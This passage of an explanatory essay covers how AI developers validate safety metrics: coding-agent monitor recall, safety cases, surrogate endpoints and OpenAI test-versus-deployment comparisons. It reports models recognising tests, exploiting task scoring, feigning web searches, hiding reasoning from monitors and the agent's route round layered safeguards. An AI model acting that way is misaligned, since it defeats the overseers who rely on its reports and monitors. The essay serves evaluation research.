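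As an illustration, researchers tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They couldn't access models without safeguards, so they made the questions mild enough not to trigger refusals and used the scores as a proxy for those models' abilities. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

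| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance figures don't show that o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept rather than a formal safety evaluation, and all four models are now old, but the argument for reporting both results doesn't depend on these particular figures.

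Testing without safeguards has risks, as the four incidents at Anthropic showed. Ryan reports that the company has since paused many evaluations that give models internet access and monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time. These precautions are sensible, but they can widen the gap between tests and real use if customers' agents browse the web and the tested ones can't.

### What an old test is still good for

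A saturated test can still detect a decline well, even though it is bad at measuring further improvement. If a model's true failure rate is 0.2%, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce two failures on average. It would produce eight or more by chance only about once in 900 runs. A developer that suddenly sees 20 failures has strong evidence that something has gone wrong, perhaps because training for a new skill has weakened an old safeguard.

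OpenAI keeps fixed tests partly for this purpose, and often builds a new one when it finds a way that a model fails. Such tests are easy to repeat, and engineers can use a bad result to find a specific problem. Anthropic also kept single-question tests in one of its system cards, alongside a more difficult set and tests of longer conversations.

Contamination and evaluation awareness make a fixed test less sensitive to a decline in safety, but the test may still detect one. Suppose a model recognises 67% of test cases and never fails those, and its failure rate in real use triples from 2% to 6%. The failure rate on the test also triples, from about 0.7% to 2%, so the developer would expect about 20 failures per 1,000 prompts instead of 7, which is enough to justify an investigation. But if the share of recognised cases also rose to 89%, there would still be about 7 failures, and the test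 would give no sign that the model had become less safe.

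## Tying each indicator to a stated claim

Drift is easier to detect if a publisher writes down, before collecting a number, what the number should show and which result would count against it. The publisher can do this in six steps:

1. State the outcome: which harm to prevent, and for whom.
2. Write a claim about that outcome that could turn out to be false.
3. List what would have to be true for the claim to hold.
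4. Choose an indicator for each of those conditions.
5. Set a threshold for each indicator.
6. Decide in advance what to do if an indicator crosses its threshold.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software. The company wants to prevent the agent from damaging customers' systems through actions nobody asked for, such as deleting a database while correcting a typo on a web page. It claims that the agent takes fewer than one harmful out-of-scope action per 100,000 tasks. It doesn't simply claim that the agent is safe, because no observation would contradict that. The company counts an action as out of scope if the customer didn't request it and the request didn't require it, and as harmful if it destroys data, exposes secrets or interrupts a service.

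The third step takes the most thought. A low incident count supports the claim only if the monitor covers every task, the monitor and its human reviewers recognise most harmful actions, and next month's tasks resemble this month's. Any of these conditions could fail while the count stayed low, so each needs its own indicator.

| What has to be true | Indicator | Threshold | Response to a breach |
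|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions are rare | Highest rate consistent with the evidence | 1 per 100,000 tasks | The agent must ask before changing anything outside the project folder |
| The monitor covers every task | Share of tasks with a complete monitoring log | 99.9% | Withdraw the claim for tasks without logs |
| The monitor and reviewers catch most harmful actions | Planted test cases caught | 150 of 200 | Stop publishing the rate until engineers have repaired and retested the monitor |
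| Future tasks resemble the counted ones | Share of tasks lasting over an hour | 10 points above its level when the company made the claim | Calculate a separate rate for long tasks |

The company has to choose its thresholds before it sees the results. If it first learned that the rate might be as high as 0.66 per 100,000 and then picked 1 as the limit, the claim could not have failed. It should also decide in advance how to respond to a breach, because managers who discover one in the week of a product launch will find many reasons to wait.

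OpenAI adopted a response of this kind in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitors alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they know in advance what to do when they can't tell what happened.

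### Where the procedure comes from

The steps from outcome to indicator follow the goal-question-metric method, which Victor Basili and David Weiss developed for software projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. A software team can count things like lines of code, defects and hours, but without a purpose it can't tell which counts matter. The method starts with a goal, turns it into questions, and collects only the data that answer them. In *The Goal Question Metric Approach* (1994), Basili, Caldiera and Rombach give the example of a project manager who wants the team to process change requests faster. One question is how fast the team processes them now. The average time per request and the share of requests that exceed a time limit both help answer it.

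That method links a metric to a purpose but doesn't require anyone to predict the answer. Any average time would answer the question. A claim with a threshold is more demanding because some values of the metric would contradict it.

Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the standard, a developer writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in it. Each indicator combines a metric with a threshold, and a breach casts doubt on the claim.

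Suppose a developer claims that its car passes within a metre of a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 miles. If the car does so five times in 10,000 miles, the claim is probably false, even if nobody was hurt. Engineers then have to look for the fault, which may be in the car, the argument or the measurement. The indicator can therefore reveal a problem before there is a crash. Average journey time would not be a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. UL 4600 leaves developers to choose and justify their own thresholds.

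*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, a developer must show how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, so a critic can challenge a particular step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, but leaves open when and how to update a safety case after deployment.

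In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, published the same year, Cârlan and colleagues propose software that connects the claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. Engineers in other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it, but this works less well for AI models because their abilities and users keep changing. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the claims that depend on it so that people can review them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. They don't address whether the original argument is correct, so their system can't fix a safety case that was flawed from the start.

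David Manheim, who helped classify Goodhart failures into four types, describes a general process for designing metrics in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). The designer first studies the system, including what causes what and whom the metric will affect. The designer then identifies the goals, decides which properties matter most (such as cost, speed, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption), and lists possible measures along with what each fails to capture. Next, the designer plans for how people will use the metric and how it might go wrong. Finally, the designer sets a date for reviewing the metric and lists events that would trigger an earlier review.

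Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would cheat before anyone else has a reason to. For the coding agent, an obvious trick is to count each task as ten smaller ones. The number of incidents would stay the same, so the incident rate would fall by 90%. The company can prevent this by defining a task as one request from a customer. An engineer could also plant easier test cases, so the company can have a different team write them.

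### Testing the claim about the coding agent

Suppose the invented agent completes 4 million tasks in one quarter, and reviewers confirm that 12 of the actions the monitor flagged were harmful and out of scope. The company also mixes 200 test cases into the ordinary traffic, each a recording of an agent doing something harmful and out of scope. It counts a test case as caught only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer who doesn't know it is a test confirms it. The monitor and reviewers catch 170, so the estimated recall is 85%.

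Dividing recorded incidents by recall, as with the recorded-rate formula when false alarms are negligible, gives

12 / 0.85 ≈ 14.1 harmful actions in 4 million tasks,

or about 0.35 per 100,000. The claim allows up to 1 per 100,000, which would be 40 harmful actions in the quarter.

Both the count and the recall could have come out well by luck. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, under which 12 confirmed incidents are consistent with a long-run average as high as about 21. A result of 170 out of 200 is consistent with a true recall as low as about 79%. Combining the two unfavourable limits gives

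21 / 0.79 ≈ 26.5 harmful actions in 4 million tasks,

or about 0.66 per 100,000, so the claim still holds. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too favourable, so the company can have at least 95% confidence in the combined result.

The company can also work out in advance which counts would change its conclusion. With recall at 170 out of 200, it could confirm up to 20 incidents and still support the claim. If it confirmed 49 or more, the evidence would show that the claim was false. From 21 to 48, the evidence would be too weak to support or refute the claim. Under the first row of the table, those middle results count as a breach, because the threshold applies to the highest rate consistent with the evidence. A company that applied the threshold to its best estimate instead could confirm 33 incidents before it had to act.

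The calculation assumes that incidents are independent. If one faulty update caused eight of the 12, the company in effect observed only five separate failures, and the next faulty update might cause 80. The company should then widen the range and report the update separately. The company also needs data from enough tasks. Even if a perfect monitor found no incidents in 100,000 tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three per 100,000, so a start-up with that little use couldn't support this claim.

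### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

The result depends on the monitor and reviewers catching real harmful actions about as often as planted ones. If the long-run average of confirmed incidents is 21, the claim fails once they catch less than about 52% of real harmful actions, because 21 / 0.52 is about 40, the claimed limit. Even if the average is only 12, the number counted, the claim fails below 30%.

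True recall could easily be that low if the planted cases were too obvious. Suppose real harmful actions are of two types. Blatant ones, such as deleting a database, resemble the planted cases, and the monitor and reviewers catch 85% of them. They catch only 10% of subtle ones, such as quietly weakening a password check. If 73% of the real harmful actions were subtle, overall recall would be

0.27 × 85% + 0.73 × 10% ≈ 30%.

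The agent would then have taken about 40 harmful actions in the quarter, and the company would have confirmed about 12 of them. The record would be the same as before, but the rate of harmful actions would be at the limit instead of a third of it.

Planting more cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. With 1,700 caught out of 2,000, the lower limit for recall would rise from about 79% to 83%, and the upper estimate of the rate would fall from 0.66 to 0.63. Those figures would be more precise for blatant actions but still wouldn't cover subtle ones. The company would learn more by spending the same money on 200 cases of a new kind.

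Developers can make test cases realistic by copying real failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that works on its own for long periods revealed novel failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in production, which is good evidence that such tests measure something real. It also says that an evaluation should match the kinds and lengths of task that the model will meet in use.

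Tests built from past incidents can include only those that somebody noticed, so they will tend to resemble the harm that people and monitors already catch. A monitor might score 95% on copies of past incidents because engineers tuned it to those same incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents. That mixture is sensible because people inventing an attack can think of things that no agent has yet done or that no monitor has yet caught.

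The invented company should therefore publish recall separately for each type of planted case. If it reported 85% for deleted files and 10% for weakened security, readers could see how much the claim depended on the mix of cases. They can't see this from a single average, which the company controls by choosing how many cases of each type to plant.

### What "100% of actions monitored" could refute

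Suppose the same company had published only that it monitored 100% of the agent's actions. An agent that took 30 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks would have taken 1,200 in the quarter. If the monitor and reviewers missed 99% of those, the company would have confirmed 12. The published statement would have been true in that case and also if the agent had taken no harmful actions, so readers can't use it to test a claim about the rate of harm.

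The coverage figure can test a narrower claim, that no task bypasses the monitor, which is one of the conditions in the company's table. Suppose 40% of tasks turned out to run without the monitor, and that those tasks were just as likely to involve harm. The company would have been looking for harmful actions in only 60% of its traffic, so the upper estimate would rise to

21 / (0.60 × 0.79) ≈ 44 harmful actions in 4 million tasks,

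or 1.1 per 100,000. The evidence would no longer support the claim, although the agent, the monitor and the number of confirmed incidents were the same. A company that publishes its coverage next to its recall and its incident count gives readers everything they need for this calculation.

### What OpenAI proposed in 2026

OpenAI made two proposals in 2026 that resemble parts of this procedure. The earlier one, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), asks outside evaluators to state which claim a test was designed to support and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It separates three types of claim, each of which needs a different harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry.

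| Claim | Test it needs | What goes wrong with the wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build | A weak set-up makes the model look less capable |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with shared or standardised harnesses | A difference in set-up looks like a difference between models |
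| The safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's budget | Simple attacks support only a claim about simple attacks |

The first row matters most when a developer wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, raised the limit for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A low score at 10 million tokens could support the claim that the model can't do the task within that limit, but not that it can't do the task at all.

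A score can also be weaker evidence for a claim than it appears. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tasks or their scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI therefore wants every report to describe how evaluators checked for such shortcuts, as well as refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

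The playbook does not cover the type of claim in the coding-agent example. In a footnote, it notes that it does not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensities (what the model tends to do, rather than what it can do). The omission is understandable because an evaluator can test a capability by trying until the model succeeds, but measuring a propensity requires knowing how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A set-up that draws out the behaviour changes that frequency.

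The later proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company.

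The safety case would cover how developers train the model to behave and how they contain and monitor it. Developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines also call for monitoring with high recall. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes two rules for responding to a breach. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company must immediately start a prepared plan for pausing all related training.

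The guidelines add an assigned opponent, which goal-question-metric and UL 4600 don't emphasise. Once a team has written its safety case, a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a "dissent report" that the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. The leaders responsible for a run would reportedly also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them reason to take the case seriously, but also to prefer claims that will not fail.

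By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought they would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice if it implemented them fully.

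Some of the resulting claims are specific enough to test. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations now assessing OpenAI's models, will examine four of them:

- Training gave the models no reason to practise subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests and simulated attacks fail to provoke it.
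- No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

Each of these claims could be false, and a single confirmed attempt would refute the one about internal use. But the absence of recorded attempts supports that claim only to the extent that the claim about detection is true. The two claims are related in the same way as the coding agent's 12 incidents and its 85% recall. If Apollo found that models could hide their reasoning from the monitors, the same clean record would lose most of its value as evidence.

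### Claims that are too easy

A company that writes its own claim can write one it is sure to meet. If the coding company had claimed fewer than one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, the limit for the quarter would have been 4,000. With 12 confirmed incidents, the claim would have held even if the monitor and reviewers had missed 99% of harmful actions. A company can also make a claim easier to meet through its definitions, for instance by treating damage as harmful only if the customer can't restore the data from a backup.

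When a weak claim is written down, readers can at least see how weak it is. They can multiply the rate by the number of tasks and ask whether 4,000 damaged systems a quarter is acceptable, which they can't do with "our agent is safe". They can also compare the rate with others. If contractors who do the same work cause harm in one task in 50,000, a limit of one in 1,000 looks far too high. Someone writing a dissent report could make this point before publication, provided they are free to challenge the choice of claim as well as the evidence for it.

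Experience in other industries shows that people can produce a safety case without properly examining the risks. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades, and preparing the document became a paperwork exercise. No format prevents that, but a claim with a threshold and an automatic response is harder to treat as paperwork than a long description of good practice, because someone eventually has to compare the claim with a number.

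### Thresholds as value judgements

Setting a limit on harmful actions, such as one per 100,000 tasks, is a judgment, because no calculation shows that one is acceptable and two are not. The right limit depends on how bad the damage is, how useful the agent is, and whether the people harmed are the ones who benefit. A company that makes money from the agent will tend to favour a higher limit than its customers would.

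A company that refuses to set a threshold still makes this judgement, because whoever approves the release has decided that the risk is acceptable without saying what it is. If the company publishes its estimate along with a threshold, people who disagree with the threshold can apply their own. At an upper estimate of 0.66 per 100,000, a bank that can tolerate only 0.5 should not use the agent yet, while a hobbyist may accept 5.

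InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI goes, and it prefers to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Agreeing on a limit is a political decision, and it doesn't settle the factual question of whether the indicator measures the right thing. A society could agree on exactly how much capability to allow and still have the limit fail because capability rose without a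 matching change in the indicator.

Thresholds can also change behaviour. Manheim describes a regulation that limited airline crews' duty hours and required airlines to log them. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now work longer than before. The coding company could likewise weaken its safeguards because its estimate of 0.35 is well below its limit of 1. It could guard against this by adding a second claim, that the rate will not rise from one quarter to the next. A limit is still better than a score to maximise in one respect, because a company comfortably below the limit has little reason to game the metric.

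A rate also doesn't measure the total number of harmful actions. If customers gave the agent ten times as many tasks, a rate of 1 per 100,000 would allow 400 harmful actions a quarter instead of 40. A company that cares about total damage needs to limit the number of harmful actions as well as the rate.

### Catastrophes without a usable rate

For some outcomes a single event is too many, and nobody can estimate a rate in advance. To support a claim that its agent causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in 10 million tasks, the coding company would need about 30 million harmless tasks, and any evidence against the claim would be a catastrophe. Even 30 million tasks would prove little if the agent behaved well until it had an opportunity to do something worse, because the tasks would not be independent trials with a constant risk. Nobody can validate a metric for an event that may happen only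 once. Manheim mentions a similar difficulty with a proposal to trigger payments from any company that earns windfall profits by inventing general AI.

The company can still make claims about the conditions that a catastrophe would require. It could claim that the agent has no network route to the servers that store its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), that a skilled team given a month can't get the agent out of its sandbox, and that the agent tries to get unauthorised passwords less than once per million tasks. Each claim could fail a test without anyone being harmed, and the company could shut the agent down at the first failure.

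Turning such conditions back into a probability requires knowing how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If a single cause, such as one stolen administrator password, disables all three in 0.1% of cases, the chance is at least one in 1,000. An agent trying to get round the safeguards would look for such a cause. Testing each safeguard alone can't reveal it, so the developer would also need to attack all three at once, and even then it would learn only about the attacks its testers had thought of. For harms of this kind, a developer can use the procedure to find out that a particular safeguard has failed and that it should stop, but not to get a defensible number for the chance of catastrophe while all the safeguards appear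 to work.

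## Checking indicators against outcomes and revising them

A company can attach an indicator to a precise claim and still be wrong about how the indicator relates to harm. Checking that relationship requires measuring the harm too. Medical researchers have decades of experience with this problem because they often use surrogate endpoints, which are outcomes that are quicker to measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of strokes or deaths. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as a main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

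### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Researchers first confirmed that a drug could suppress a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo, so the treatment worked for everyone in the trial by the surrogate measure.

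Patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

| Cause of death | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
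| Anything else | 3 | 5 |

The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Nonfatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so counting near misses would not have revealed the danger either.

Suppressing extra heartbeats with these drugs made patients' risk worse, but the heartbeats could still identify patients at high risk. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's finding too broadly, to people with many kinds of heart disease, when the trial had enrolled only people within two years of a heart attack. Similarly, a developer that has checked a refusal score against harm among chatbot users still doesn't know whether the score works for coding agents.

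### When a stand-in is valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989, as Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, recount. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the outcome that matters. Prentice stated his criteria in terms of how quickly patients reach the outcome, but the two main ones are easier to follow as probabilities. The surrogate has to predict the outcome:

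P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).

It also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Under the second criterion, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this criterion as a surrogate for death in patients taking encainide or flecainide. If extra heartbeats had captured the drugs' whole effect, reducing them would also have reduced deaths.

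For an AI metric, *Z* could be an update to a model, *S* the model's refusal rate and *T* the harm to users. The second criterion then requires that two updates that produce the same refusal rate lead to the same harm, however the developer achieved that rate. The criterion would fail if one update taught the model to recognise dangerous requests and the other taught it to recognise the test prompts.

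*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that a treatment can improve a surrogate on average and still make the outcome worse, even when the surrogate affects the outcome. According to the paper, Prentice's criteria don't rule this out.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests. For 900 of them an answer leads to harm 1% of the time, and for the other 100 it leads to harm half the time. The assistant refuses 80% of the milder requests and 90% of the dangerous ones, so it answers 180 and 10 of them. The expected number of harms is

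180 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.8.

After an update, the assistant refuses 95% of the milder requests and 80% of the dangerous ones. Its overall refusal rate rises from 81% to 93.5%, but the expected number of harms is now

45 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5.

Every refusal in this example prevents some harm, and the update produced more refusals, yet harm rose by about half.

Researchers who want stronger evidence combine many trials. Within one trial, they can check whether patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. Across trials, they can check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Weir and Taylor describe a separate R² for each question, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well one quantity predicts the other. Someone judging a new drug needs the across-trial R², because the decision depends on the drug's effect. Guidance for Britain's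 National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which Weir and Taylor quote, warns against relying on the patient-level association alone, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

### An equivalent check for AI

To repeat this check for a safety metric, a developer could give each update to a random half of users for a month, leave the other half on the old version, and measure both the score and the harm for each version. Each update would then add one point to a graph of change in score against change in harm.

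Simply comparing harm before and after a release would be a much weaker check, because harm also changes for other reasons. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in real conversations. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product, which a before-and-after comparison would mix in with the effect of the release.

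With enough updates, the developer could estimate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts any improvement in the outcome. Suppose that over a dozen updates, each 10% cut in unsafe test answers has gone with a 4% cut in harmful incidents, and that 95% of updates land within 8 percentage points of that pattern. The improvement needed to be confident of any benefit is then

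8 / 0.4 = 20%.

An update that cut unsafe test answers by 15% would have an expected benefit of 6%, but harm could plausibly have risen by 2%.

To check a safety metric against outcomes, a developer would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the metric. If the same program grades the test answers and the real conversations, its mistakes will make the two sets of grades agree more than they should. Researchers who study AI tests often can't get an independent measure. Wang and colleagues compared tests for AI agents with outside criteria, but those criteria were also stand-ins for real harm.

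Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a surrogate in a trial consider collecting the real outcome as well, so that later researchers can compare the two. They also want researchers to tell participants that a trial uses a surrogate, but they couldn't find a published trial report with an example good enough to quote. AI developers could similarly state alongside each score whether anyone has compared it with harm, and for which product.

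### OpenAI's scores and what its models did later

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to this check than most developers have. They asked whether scores like those in OpenAI's system cards had predicted how often its models would misbehave after release. The scores came from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content and three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

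The scores moved in the same direction as the real rate in 16 of 27 cases. Coin tosses would do at least that well 22% of the time. Three of the misses involved extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer on the test, so the scores predicted no change. Without those three, the scores matched the direction in 16 of 24 cases, and coin tosses would do at least that well 8% of the time. The scores may give slight information about direction, but the cases aren't fully independent, so these percentages are rough.

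| Release | Kind of content | Unsafe answers on the test | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0% to 0% | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |

The sexual-content score improved with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by two thirds. The hate score also improved, and the real rate did fall, but by about half rather than the almost nine tenths that the score implied.

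OpenAI chose these prompts for their difficulty, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses. To predict ordinary behaviour, Williams and colleagues instead took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of the 27 cases, and in 12 of the 13 in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of those 13.

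The random sample did not beat a much simpler forecast of GPT-5.4's rates, which was that they would equal the previous model's. The researchers scored forecasts by how improbable they made the actual results. If a forecast gave a behaviour a rate of *p*, and it occurred *K* times in *N* answers, the penalty was

−*K* ln *p* − (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*).

The random sample had a smaller penalty in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse overall. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

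They count misbehaviour, so their results don't show whether anybody was hurt. Their main data also exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap between tests and use in a medical study, where models with strong test results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

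Outside researchers rarely have production data to compare with their test results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between how useful people expect benchmarks to be and how useful they are for judging deployed systems. Five interviews are too few to show how common that view is. Outsiders can do a weaker version of OpenAI's check with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were correct 64% of the time.

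### Random audits

An evaluator with access to a company's logs can measure harm without relying on the company's detector by drawing a random sample of everything the system did, much as Facebook does to estimate prevalence. Reviewers then check the sample without knowing which actions the detector flagged. Reviewing only flagged actions would show how many alarms were false, but not what the detector missed.

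Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a month, and a monitor and its reviewers confirm 600 of them as harmful. An auditor draws 50,000 actions at random and finds 15 harmful ones. The sample is 1/200 of the total, so the auditor estimates that the month had 3,000 harmful actions and that the monitor's recall is about 600 / 3,000, or 20%. With only 15 cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 12% to 36%, but the auditor can rule out that the monitor catches most harmful actions.

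The auditor can get more from the same effort by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose 1 million of the actions changed live systems, and the auditor draws 25,000 from those and 25,000 from the other 9 million. Each harmful action in the first sample stands for 40, and each one in the second stands for 360. If the auditor finds 60 and 2, the estimate is

60 × 40 + 2 × 360 = 3,120.

The random error falls from about 26% of the estimate to 19%. But one more case in the second sample would add 360 to the total, so the auditor can't neglect the actions that seem safe.

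Reviewers also miss some harmful actions, and having two people review the same sample separately makes it possible to estimate how many. If one finds 12 harmful actions, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, then the second reviewer caught two thirds of what the first caught. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the harmful actions in the sample, there are about 10 / (2/3), or 15, which is one more than the 14 they found between them. The estimate will be too low if some harm is so subtle that both tend to miss it. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful, and the developers Li and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to get raters to agree on safety questions.

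Reading 50,000 actions at a minute each takes about 830 hours. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but if it is the same model as the monitor, it will probably overlook the same cases. An auditor can also keep the sample and review part of it again a year later, when people know more about which actions led to harm. If the count rises, the original figure was too low.

### Indicators held back from the developer

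An evaluator who suspects that a developer has trained toward a test can keep part of it secret. Suppose the evaluator writes 2,000 prompts, splits them at random into halves that should be about equally difficult, and publishes one half. A model scores 90% on both. A year later, its successor scores 98% on the published half and 92% on the secret half. This 6-point gap has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 6 of the 8 points gained on the published half do not carry over to similar prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

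It is hard to keep a test secret from the developer of the model being tested. Prompts sent to the model through the developer's servers may remain in its logs, so the evaluator needs either an agreement that the developer won't read them or a copy of the model to run on other machines. The developer can also learn about the test from the scores if it receives them often enough, which an evaluator can limit by reporting only once or twice a year.

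Secrecy also makes a test less fair, since a developer can't point out that a prompt is ambiguous or that the grader is wrong. The evaluator could address this by publishing the secret half of the test after each round and writing a new one. An auditor could also wait until the end of a quarter to choose which of 20 possible measures to calculate, so that a developer would have to do reasonably well on all of them. These methods can't fix a badly chosen measure. For example, a secret test of rude language would be hard to game but would still be poor evidence about sabotage.

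### The Hugging Face breach

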